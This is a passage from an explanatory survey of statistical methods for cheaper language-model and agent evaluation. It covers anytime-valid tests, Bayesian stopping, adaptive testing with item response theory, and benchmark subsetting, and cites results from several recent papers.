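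Planned looks lose much less power than the confidence sequence above. If a batch of 200 runs would detect a difference 90% of the time, a test with four planned looks within the same 200 runs detects it about 89% of the time with O'Brien-Fleming's thresholds and 84% with Pocock's, by the normal approximation. The confidence sequence, checked after every run, detects it about 70% of the time. A group sequential test is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who can schedule the looks. The confidence sequence is worth the lost power if testing may well continue past run 200.

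The same happens in small tests. Within 19 runs, the 20% bet detects a model with a true rate of 50% in 82% of tests, while the batch of 19 from the previous section detects it in 92%. If the bettor may continue indefinitely, detection takes about 13 runs on average, while the SPRT reaches a verdict in an average of 9.4.

An e-process can also stay low because the data contain too little evidence, even if the method is not weak. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared policies for generating answers under time limits, such as answering immediately or sampling several answers first. No comparison reached 20, the threshold for the 5% level. The largest value was 3.675, from two policies that differed on only 3 of 120 prompts. A batch test could not have separated them either, since three differences in the same direction have a one-sided p-value of 12.5%.

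### Fewer labels for one model's score

Anytime-valid methods can recover some of the cost by making each result less noisy. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for benchmarks where grading is the expensive part, for example because people have to judge the answers. A much smaller language model first helps to predict the score of every item in the pool. The evaluator then draws items for grading, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable. After each draw, the estimate of the model's average loss (its error rate, if each wrong answer counts as 1) is

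(known losses + predicted losses for the rest)/N + (actual loss − predicted loss)/(Nq),

where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability with which the evaluator drew that item. The second term corrects the predictions. Dividing by q compensates for drawing some items more often than others, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Bad predictions make the test longer without raising its error rate.

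The tests measured how many items needed grading before the full width of the 95% interval fell to 5 points. The figures are medians over six pairs of small and large models, with 50 repetitions.

| Benchmark | Standard e-process, random items | New estimate, no predictions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
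| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needs 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. But 62% to 82% of that saving comes from a better way of building the interval, as the middle column shows, where the evaluator draws items at random and uses no predictions. Both methods also need more labels than a planned batch. A batch of about 1,540 random labels would give an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, and the full method needs at least twice that many.

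*CELEUS* is more reliable than Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups items using the same results it then analyses. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, the intervals from *CELEUS* missed the true value in 2.1% of trials, compared with 16.1% for Cer-Eval. But *CELEUS* saves only on grading, because the large model must first answer every item in the pool. Stopping early would therefore be pointless for an agent test that costs hundreds of dollars a run.

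In a preliminary paper, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) instead try to reduce the number of runs. They use records of how earlier models answered the same questions to predict the new model's chance of success on each one, and use these predictions to guide both the choice of questions and the bets. In synthetic tests, with a bank of 500 questions in the simplest case, they counted the questions needed to reach a given interval width. They found no selection rule that was best everywhere, and drawing questions uniformly at random was often competitive with more elaborate rules.

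Part of the reason is the division by q. If a rule almost never draws certain questions, drawing one of them can change the estimate enormously. The bettor must then keep every stake small to avoid bankruptcy, so evidence accumulates slowly. Predictions were also less useful when the new model differed a lot from the earlier ones, as a new frontier model might.

### Rankings and leaderboards

In a ranking, early stopping inflates errors, and so does testing many pairs of models. SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, handles both problems for rankings based on people's choices between two models' answers. It keeps an e-process for each pair of models and uses a tournament to decide which pair to compare next. According to *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), it divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs.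 Twenty models form 380 such pairs, which raises the threshold each e-process must reach at the 5% level from 20 to 7,600. Because an e-process grows roughly exponentially when one model is better, reaching the higher threshold takes only about three times as many comparisons.

Khosravi and Huo address the more common type of benchmark, where all models answer the same questions. For each ordered pair of models, imaginary gamblers stake between 3% and 50% of their capital on the first outscoring the second. Any complete ordering of the models implies that some of these bets should lose. The evaluator discards an ordering when the average wealth from those bets reaches 1/α, and publishes only the ranks on which all the remaining orderings agree.

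They simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items, checking the results 200 times in each simulation. Standard rank intervals at the 5% level made at least one false statement in 30% or 51% of simulations, depending on the test used to construct them. The new method did so in 1.6%. When the evaluator looked only once, the standard intervals' error rates stayed below 5%, at 3.3% and 3.6%.

On stored results for 395 models, Khosravi and Huo stopped testing each model once it was clear whether it belonged in the top three. This settled the question for every model with 6.2% of the runs in a full MMLU evaluation. Most of the models were far from the top three, so they were easy to rule out. Among the twenty best models, the same question took 31% of the runs. An important part of the saving also comes from dropping models one by one. In a simulation, this approach used 22% of the full evaluation,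 while testing all the models until the last one was settled used 84%.

Models with similar scores remain hard to rank. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed the order of half the pairs among the top twenty models, but halfway through ARC-Challenge, a smaller set of science questions, it had confirmed almost none. At a single planned look halfway through, it confirmed about as many pairs as the strongest batch method on five of six benchmarks, and 4 percentage points fewer on the sixth. This loss is smaller than the calculations for a single comparison would suggest, but batch methods confirmed more pairs at earlier looks. The guarantee also requires a fixed list of models, so it does not cover a leaderboard that keeps adding new ones.

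### Searching for failures

Testers who look for weaknesses often pick each case after seeing how the model handled the last one. Their average score doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy, because they deliberately seek out hard cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) instead test whether the model meets a minimum accuracy on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs.

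If the minimum accuracy is 80% and the bets are suited to an accuracy of 50%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.5 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.625. This is the earlier example with success and failure exchanged. If the claim is true, a bet against any qualifying subgroup at best breaks even on average, so the auditor can switch subgroups on a hunch without raising the false positive rate.

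An audit that finds no weaknesses is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will have found a failing subgroup by the time it has used a budget of m cases. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed that particular audit. They prove that no valid test can reject it before case m with a probability higher than the test's error rate. A pass shows that the system has no failing subgroups only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed.

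Their experiments show how much this condition matters. In one, they introduced faults into simulated answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and repeated each audit 100 times. An auditor that learned from earlier results found the faults far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed the faulty system. An auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases when it already knew where the faults were.

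In the other, Zhou and colleagues checked how well a language model extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across individual categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being given the category labels.

### A 74-fold saving in poker

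*AV-AIVAT* advertises the largest saving of any of these studies, with "74× Cheaper Agent Evaluation" in its full title. Li and colleagues used 71,439 recorded poker hands to estimate how much 15 configurations of language-model agents win or lose per hand. Each hand costs $0.07 to $0.30 to play, and the result depends mostly on luck.

Their method builds on AIVAT, an existing way of removing luck from poker scores. If an agent receives strong cards, AIVAT estimates how much more they are worth than an average deal and subtracts that amount. It makes a similar correction for the agent's own random choices. These corrections average zero, so they don't change the expected score. They reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.4.

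A batch test would also need about 54 times fewer hands with that reduction, because the number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. The figure of 74 comes from comparing corrected scores with raw scores under the same stopping rule, for an interval of plus or minus one big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), so it doesn't measure the savings from stopping early instead of playing a fixed number of hands. The remaining factor of about 1.4 between 54 and 74 reflects how the interval narrows as hands accumulate, and perhaps also early stops when the first few hands happen to vary little.

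Those early stops may be a problem, because the interval behind the figure of 74 is only approximately valid in small samples. With a target of plus or minus half a big blind, the typical corrected test stopped after 57 hands. The false positive rate on corrected scores averaged 12.4%, compared with the nominal 5%.

Li and colleagues also used an interval with an exact guarantee, which almost eliminated the saving, giving a median ratio of 1.37. This interval requires a limit B on how much one hand can win or lose, and its half-width after t hands is at least 4B ln(2/α)/t. With B at 200 big blinds and α at 5%, reaching a half-width of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, however little luck remains in the scores. The ratio is only indicative, because the limit of 200, though certain for raw scores, may not hold for corrected ones.

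Success-or-failure scores avoid this difficulty because they always lie between 0 and 1, but an evaluator who scores agents by money earned or hours saved would still face it.

### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it after each run. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each prompt. If the prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution and the model shows the behaviour of interest in r of n runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The paper also uses these posteriors to decide which prompt to run next.

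*Knowing When to Stop* applies a Bayesian model to whole evaluations and stops sampling where the estimates are already precise or stable. In a representative evaluation with 200 items and 10 runs of each, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine validation settings, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. The reduction depends heavily on the original plan, since running each item once instead of 10 times would have removed 90% of the runs, often with little loss of precision.

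The posterior does not depend on why the evaluator stopped. After 7 successes in 10 runs, the posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned 10 runs or stopped on a whim. The posterior also gives a long-run guarantee, but only on average over the prior. If the success rates of the models tested follow the prior, at most 5% of the claims made with 95% posterior probability are false.

The guarantee does not hold for each success rate separately. Suppose the evaluator considers all rates equally likely at first, and declares that a model solves more than half the tasks as soon as the posterior probability of this reaches 95%. The evaluator will then make this declaration if the first four runs all succeed. For a model that solves exactly half the tasks, the rule leads to a false declaration within 20 runs in about 17% of tests, and almost certainly would eventually if the runs continued.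 An evaluator who mostly tests models that solve close to half the tasks will see error rates well above 5%.

Stopping when an estimate is precise is less risky than stopping when it is favourable, because precision depends mainly on the number of runs. When the success rate is near 0%, however, precision also depends on the results. A string of failures narrows the posterior, so the test may end before a rare success appears. The rule in *Knowing When to Stop* is more conservative for weak models, where rare successes matter most.

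A Bayesian evaluator can also get the stricter guarantee by stopping on a different quantity, an e-process for the hypothesis that the model solves at most half the tasks. To compute it, the evaluator takes the likelihood ratio of each success rate above 50% to a rate of 50%, then averages these ratios over a prior on the higher rates. With a uniform prior, the e-process is only 6.2 after four straight successes. Stopping when it reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for every success rate up to 50%, but requires seven successes in a row instead of four.

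## Choosing the next test item from the results so far

Besides stopping a test early, an evaluator can save runs by skipping items whose result is nearly certain. Exam boards for nurses and doctors do this with computerized adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers to earlier ones. Several research groups have tried this method on language models.

### How an adaptive test picks an item

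Item response theory (IRT) puts models that answered different items on a common scale by giving each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The evaluator calibrates the items beforehand, estimating each one's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from the answers of earlier test-takers. The ability scale is usually set so that those test-takers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

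The information that an item provides about ability is

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information about the model's ability is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success, and it grows with the square of the item's discrimination. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information).

Suppose a model's estimated ability is 0.5 and the evaluator has three items left:

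| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 12% | 0.42 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 95% | 0.10 |

Item B is the best choice because it discriminates much better than item A, even though A matches the model's ability exactly. The model will probably fail item B. If the standard error so far is 0.5, a failure lowers the estimate only to 0.45, while a success raises it to 0.89. The evaluator then recalculates the remaining items' information at the new estimate, runs the most informative one, and repeats the process until the standard error reaches a target.

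A standard error of 0.3 requires a total information of 11.1. This takes 45 items of discrimination 1 if each item's difficulty equals the model's ability, 106 if every item is 2 units too easy, and 629 if every item is 4 units too easy. Adaptive selection therefore depends on having enough items with difficulty near the model's ability.

### Savings over a random sample

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive test called ATLAS from the stored answers of more than 3,000 open models. They calibrated the items on 90% of the models and tested the method on the rest. Their formula includes a third parameter for lucky guesses. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative ones, to spread use across more items, and stops after 30 to 500 items.

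The advertised saving is up to 90% of the items in a full benchmark. A comparison with 100 randomly chosen items is more useful, because a random sample is also much shorter than the full benchmark. The errors below are average differences from the model's accuracy on the full benchmark, with ATLAS at its strictest precision target:

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Error, ATLAS | Error, 100 random items |
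|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS therefore needs 30% to 59% fewer items than a random sample of similar accuracy. It does better when the evaluator wants the ability estimate itself. On HellaSwag, its average error in θ was 0.157, compared with 0.240 for the 100 random items.

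The error Li and colleagues measured is still about twice what it should be. ATLAS stopped at a standard error of 0.1, which implies an average error of about 0.08. One possible cause is that the standard error formula treats the item estimates a and b as exact. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) calls such figures "fixed-item SEs" because they leave out the uncertainty in those estimates. Adaptive selection can make this worse, since it favours items whose discrimination the calibration overestimated. An evaluator who stops at a target precision should check the precision on models with known full scores.

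Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking (2025) uses the same loop to follow a model during training, when developers test many successive versions. They calibrated it on 102 models and fixed the number of items in each test. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. For each of 70 to 100 random splits of the models, they calibrated the items on some models and tested ten others. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

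| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Fluid | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

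The headline saving of 99.9% comes from AIR-Bench, where six adaptive items were enough for a correlation above 0.9. But 38 random items did almost as well as 38 adaptive ones and would save 99.3%. The 0.9 threshold is also fairly loose. In a ranking of ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adaptive selection helps most when a few items discriminate far better than the rest. The rule only partly held on SafetyBench, whose items varied widely in estimated discrimination. Adaptive selection beat random selection in very short tests but did clearly worse in longer ones. The benchmark had results from only 29 models, so each split left 19 for calibrating more than 11,000 items. Discrimination estimates based on 19 answers per item are mostly noise, which may explain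 the poor results in longer tests.

### A medical test calibrated on students

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had a much better calibration. It used 2,815 secret multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam, with item parameters estimated from the answers of over 40,000 medical students. Each of 38 models took the whole set and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive tests averaged 37 questions and eight minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for the whole set, and the two ability estimates correlated at 0.988.

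Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise result. In a simulation with the same questions, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 adaptively chosen questions or 89 random ones, both about 97% or 98% fewer than the full exam. Compared with random selection, adaptive selection saved about a third of the questions.

The saving was smallest for the best models. The hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, and 14 of the 38 models had abilities above that when estimated from the full set. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of 2.25 and needed 73 questions, while models near the middle of the scale needed 23. Evaluators of frontier models are mostly interested in this upper end, where a question set written for students lacks suitable items.

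Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests reproduced the full ranking exactly, which is surprising given the tests' precision. Four of the models had full-set abilities of 0.97 or 0.98. With independent errors of about 0.3, a test would rank those four correctly only about once in 24 attempts. The close correlation is plausible for models with such a wide range of abilities, but the perfect ranking needs an independent check.

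### Keeping the original score as the target

An ability estimate differs from a success rate. Li and colleagues describe two models that both solved 83.3% of WinoGrande but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one solved more of the hard items. The difference in ability may be informative, but an evaluator whose safety threshold is a success rate on a stated set of tasks needs the success rate.

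IRT can convert ability back into expected accuracy, but the result then depends on the item parameters. The alternative is the weighting that *CELEUS* uses for items drawn with unequal probabilities, which also works without predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this active testing when the evaluator adjusts the probabilities as results arrive. Suppose a benchmark has N items and each draw picks item i with probability qᵢ. After n draws, the estimate of the average result is

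(1/n) × Σ xᵢ/(Nqᵢ),

where xᵢ is the result of the item drawn and the sum runs over all n draws. An item that comes up twice as often as in a uniform draw counts half as much each time. The evaluator only has to set the probabilities before each draw and give every item some chance.

Unequal probabilities can make the estimate much noisier. The variance of a single draw is

(1/N²) × Σ xᵢ²/qᵢ − μ²,

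where the sum runs over all N items and μ is the true average.

For example, take a benchmark with 500 easy items, of which a model fails 10%, and 500 hard ones, of which it fails 50%. The evaluator wants the overall failure rate, which is 30%. Hard items produce more failures, so it makes sense to draw them more often, up to a point:

| Share of draws from hard items | Weight of a hard failure | Weight of an easy failure | Draws needed to match 100 uniform draws |
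|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 82 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5.00 | 142 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10.00 | 258 |

The best split puts close to 70% of the draws on hard items and needs 18% fewer draws than uniform sampling. At 95%, the evaluator rarely draws an easy item, but each failure on one counts ten times as much as in a uniform sample, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. An evaluator who concentrates this heavily on hard items can therefore need more than twice as many runs as one who draws uniformly.

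### Random, stratified and representative batches

In this example, a simple batch design does just as well. In a stratified sample, the evaluator runs a fixed number of items from each group, calculates each group's failure rate, and averages the rates, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, 81 runs give the same precision as 100 uniform draws, because chance can no longer change the mix. If the evaluator learned the failure rates during the test and gave the hard group 62.5% of the runs, 76 runs would be enough, which would save five more runs but require waiting for results.

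The groups should match the score the evaluator wants. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) uses a benchmark score that counts every task equally, regardless of how many items each task has. Its baseline method therefore gives items in smaller tasks a higher chance of selection, so that every task contributes the same expected number of items.

A random batch is often sufficient. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) compares small models under different memory and computing limits. Running every benchmark item would have taken about 200 days, so the study used the same random subset for all configurations, including 200 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

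Other researchers select a fixed subset that represents the whole benchmark, so the evaluator can run all of its items in parallel. Anchor Points groups items that earlier models answered in similar ways and picks one from each group. tinyBenchmarks does the same with estimated IRT parameters. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects items that are closely related to the full score but not to each other, then fits a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to those items and to pairs of them. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than the other subset methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores.

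With fewer earlier models, it is hard for such methods to beat random selection. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 70 benchmarks, using results from only five earlier models. The figures are average errors, in percentage points, for subsets containing 10% of the items.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 3.2 | 5.5 |
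| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Anchor Points | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| BestRand | 2.7 | 4.8 |

BestRand is their own method. It runs five cheap models on a random pool of items, draws 128 random subsets from that pool, and keeps the one on which the five models' scores come closest to their averages over the pool. This avoids the occasional random subset that is much too easy or too hard. Such a subset raises or lowers the scores of nearly all models together, because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Ling and colleagues give the size of this common shift as

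c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's item scores, ρ is the average correlation between models, M is the number of models, and c shrinks as the subset grows. Testing more models reduces only the second term under the root. An unlucky subset therefore gives misleading scores on a leaderboard of any size, though it does less harm to the order of the models.

BestRand's advantage shrinks when there are more earlier models to learn from, and with hundreds or thousands of them it performed about as well as the best of the other methods. Even then, information-based selection may not help. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tried two ways of selecting the most informative items and found that neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking for any subset size tested.

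### Calibration on older models

Adaptive tests and representative subsets both assume that the items that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for a new one. This assumption holds very well within one group of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions separately from two random groups of 500 open models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. But both groups came from the same leaderboard, so this result is only weak evidence that the assumption holds for a later, stronger model.

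Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on models newer than those used to calibrate it. Using ARC's science questions, they calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest precision target, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The increase is moderate, but both groups were open models from the same leaderboard, and a new frontier model may differ more from the calibration group.

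An adaptive test can misestimate a new model's ability if the model has improved more on some kinds of items than on others. A uniform improvement causes no problem, because it is simply higher ability. Suppose recent training methods raise the log-odds of success on hard items by 1 beyond what the model's results on other items would predict. An adaptive test gives a strong model mostly hard items, so with items of discrimination 1, it would overstate the model's ability on the rest of the benchmark by up to 1 unit. That is more than three times a standard error of 0.3, and the reported standard error would not reflect this bias.

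*CurveShift* (2026) describes a way to check whether newer models solve more hard items than their results on other items predict. It estimates each model's ability without the hard items, then holds that estimate fixed to predict how many hard items the model will solve. The check works only for models that have answered both kinds of items, so a new model needs at least some items that the adaptive test did not select.

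Representative subsets have a similar problem. The regression Bowyer and colleagues use pulls extreme predictions toward the middle, so it underestimates the strongest models and overestimates the weakest. They advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the ones that supplied the data, since such a model may pass or fail every item in the subset.

Random sampling avoids this weakness because its accuracy does not depend on earlier models. When Ling and colleagues built subsets from older models and tested newer ones, random subsets had an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.2 for Anchor Points. Every method that learned from earlier results did worse than random selection, both in this test and when the new models came from other families or had much higher or lower scores. BestRand, which uses earlier models only to reject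 unrepresentative random subsets, had an error of 1.7 points. These comparisons again used few earlier models, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, also concludes that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from old ones.

Earlier results can still be useful if the evaluator treats them as predictions and corrects them with a random sample of the new model's results. *CELEUS* does much the same with a smaller model's predictions. Bowyer and colleagues found that a method of this kind did best at predicting stronger models' scores from weaker models' results, but that their regression did better when the new models were similar to the earlier ones.

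Calibrating on people, as in the medical test, removes the dependence on older models, but people and models may find different questions hard. The correlation of 0.988 between the short and full tests can't show whether they do, because both estimates use item parameters calibrated on students. The scores of 34 models on a separate set of 141 open-ended medical questions are better evidence, and had a correlation of about 0.83 with the adaptive estimates.

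Public leaderboards supply thousands of models' answers for free, but nobody has such records for new secret items, so calibrating those also costs money. Running 30 models on PaperBench's twenty papers, at the $9,500 a pass given earlier, would cost $285,000 and show every item to 30 models before the real test began. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT mainly for expensive benchmarks that evaluators will reuse on many models, and suggest running the full benchmark when it is small or the evaluation happens only once.

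### Comparing models that saw different items

An adaptive test gives each model its own set of items. In ATLAS, two models' tests had only 11% to 23% of their items in common on average. This makes direct comparisons less precise. If two models answer the same n items, the variance of the difference between their scores is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

where σ² is the variance of each model's item scores and ρ is the correlation between them. With different items drawn at random, the factor (1 − ρ) disappears. If the correlation is 0.5, the evaluator needs twice as many items to detect the same difference. An IRT model recovers some of this precision by adjusting for difficulty, but only if its item parameters are right for both models.

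Raw percentages from an adaptive test can also be misleading. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that choosing MMLU items for their information in a two-parameter model raised the average score about 8 points above the full-benchmark score. For models outside the calibration group, the gap was 10 points, and with a third parameter for guessing it was 18. Evaluators who publish such results have to report ability estimates or corrected scores.

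An adaptive test is also harder to repeat. A model that answers one early question differently may get a different sequence of items afterward, and ATLAS's random choice among the top five items can change the path even if every answer stays the same. The Ling and colleagues survey therefore recommends complete logs of the test path. An independent group can check the result only if the log includes the items, the answers, the item parameters and any sampling probabilities. With a fixed subset, the group needs only the list of items, and every model can answer the same ones.

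## Evaluations made of long agent runs

Most of the savings described so far come from benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of short questions. An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks. Each task is a long run in which the agent uses tools, and the result can vary between attempts. Evaluators can still shorten these tests, but by much less.

### What the published reductions preserve

The best-known large reduction in computation was on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks language models on about 65,000 examples. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) cut the computation by a factor of up to 200 with Flash-HELM. It tests each model on a sample of 20 first, and moves on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set only while the model might still belong in a higher tier.

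Perlitz and colleagues allowed the resulting ranks to be off by one place near the top, rising to four places from rank 20 down, and the results for seven new models stayed within these limits. The method saves the most on weak models, because a candidate for first place still takes the full test. Approximate ranks lose little here, since neighbouring models often swap places even when tested on all the examples.

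*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks. The figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, in which Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which reduced their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

The filter ranked the agents in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.95. The scores themselves were much harder to predict. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full-benchmark scores when the agents resembled earlier ones, but only 65% when they used an unfamiliar scaffold.

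The 200-fold figure applies to rough ranks for weak models and the 3-fold figure to the order of all the agents, so the two are not directly comparable. Ndzomga chose the 30–70% band to remove about half the tasks, so the 3-fold saving mostly reflects how many tasks happened to fall inside the band. It is not a limit, although the Hugging Face article treats it as one.

### Why agent tasks are hard to drop

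Agent benchmarks have too few tasks to be shrunk 200-fold. A cut that large would leave about 325 of HELM's examples, but only a quarter of one task in SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 tasks.

Agent tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between agents' results on one task and their results on another was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. The correlations are low partly because agents have different strengths and partly because of chance. Most of these benchmarks recorded a single run of each task, and on two of them agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, according to the Hugging Face article.

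Test theory has a formula for the effect of these correlations. If the average correlation between tasks is r, a score based on k tasks has

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reliability is the correlation to expect between two tests of the same length that use different tasks of the same kind. Ndzomga's correlations give these values for the full benchmarks and for random subsets as small as the filtered ones:

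| Benchmark | Average correlation between tasks | Full benchmark | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.29 | 0.95 (50 tasks) | 0.90 (21 tasks) |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.03 | 0.90 (300 tasks) | 0.75 (95 tasks) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.10 | 0.83 (45 tasks) | 0.63 (15 tasks) |
| τ-bench airline | 0.08 | 0.81 (50 tasks) | 0.71 (28 tasks) |

Ndzomga's filter probably does better than a random subset, because it drops tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails. But its rank correlations are inflated, because the subset's results also count toward the full score. On the airline tasks, the 28-task subset had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the full set of 50. If all the agents were equally good and their results differed only by luck, the two scores would still have a correlation of √(28/50), or about 0.75.

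The filter also needs earlier results. Ndzomga recommends starting with 5 to 10 fully tested agents and using about 15 for stable results. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 15 full passes at the median price of $163 cost $2,445, and the filter then saves about $95 per agent. If no public results exist, an evaluator has to test 26 more agents to recover that cost.

The filter also discards the hardest tasks, which is a problem for evaluators of frontier models. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only 4 of 65 tasks fell within the band, too few for a stable ranking. A test of dangerous abilities may have no tasks in the band if earlier models failed all of them. The chosen tasks can also become too easy if models improve suddenly, in which case Ndzomga recommends a new full run.

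Another way to save money is to make each task smaller. In PaperBench Code-Dev, the agent writes the code for a replication but doesn't run it, which cuts the cost of a pass from about $9,500 to $4,200. This version also measures a narrower ability, so its scores can't replace those of the full benchmark.

### Replaying completed benchmarks

An evaluator may not need to run every task to find out which of two agents is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used public records of completed evaluations to see how soon a partial test would have given the same answer as the full one.

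For each pair of agents, Huang put the tasks in hundreds of random orders and revealed the results in steps of 5% of the benchmark. At each step, the decision rule first required the revealed tasks to cover every group, such as every software repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang then resampled the task-by-task differences between the agents 200 times, with replacement. If one agent was ahead and its lead disappeared in at most 5% of these samples, Huang declared it better. Otherwise, the comparison stayed unresolved.

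Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rule gave the wrong answer at most 5% of the time in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, turned the rule into software that reports whether the new agent is better by a required amount, is not, needs more tasks, or has run out of budget without an answer. They also added two benchmarks. The results for the question of which agent scores higher were:

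| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Share of tasks needed | Comparisons unresolved at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 18 | 585 | 15% | 21% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 8 | 359 | 20% | 24% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 4 | 278 | 25% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 13 | 496 | 90% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software faults) | 24 | 300 | over 95% | 27% at 95% |

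On Terminal-Bench, Huang and Shen measured the budget in running time as well as in tasks. Even at 95% of the budget, the rule left about 36% of comparisons unresolved. Their results on the other benchmarks match Huang's but don't independently confirm them, because both analyses used the same records and method.

The small percentages in the first three rows still represent 70 to 88 tasks. An evaluator can't apply them to a benchmark of 50 tasks, where 15% would be only 8.

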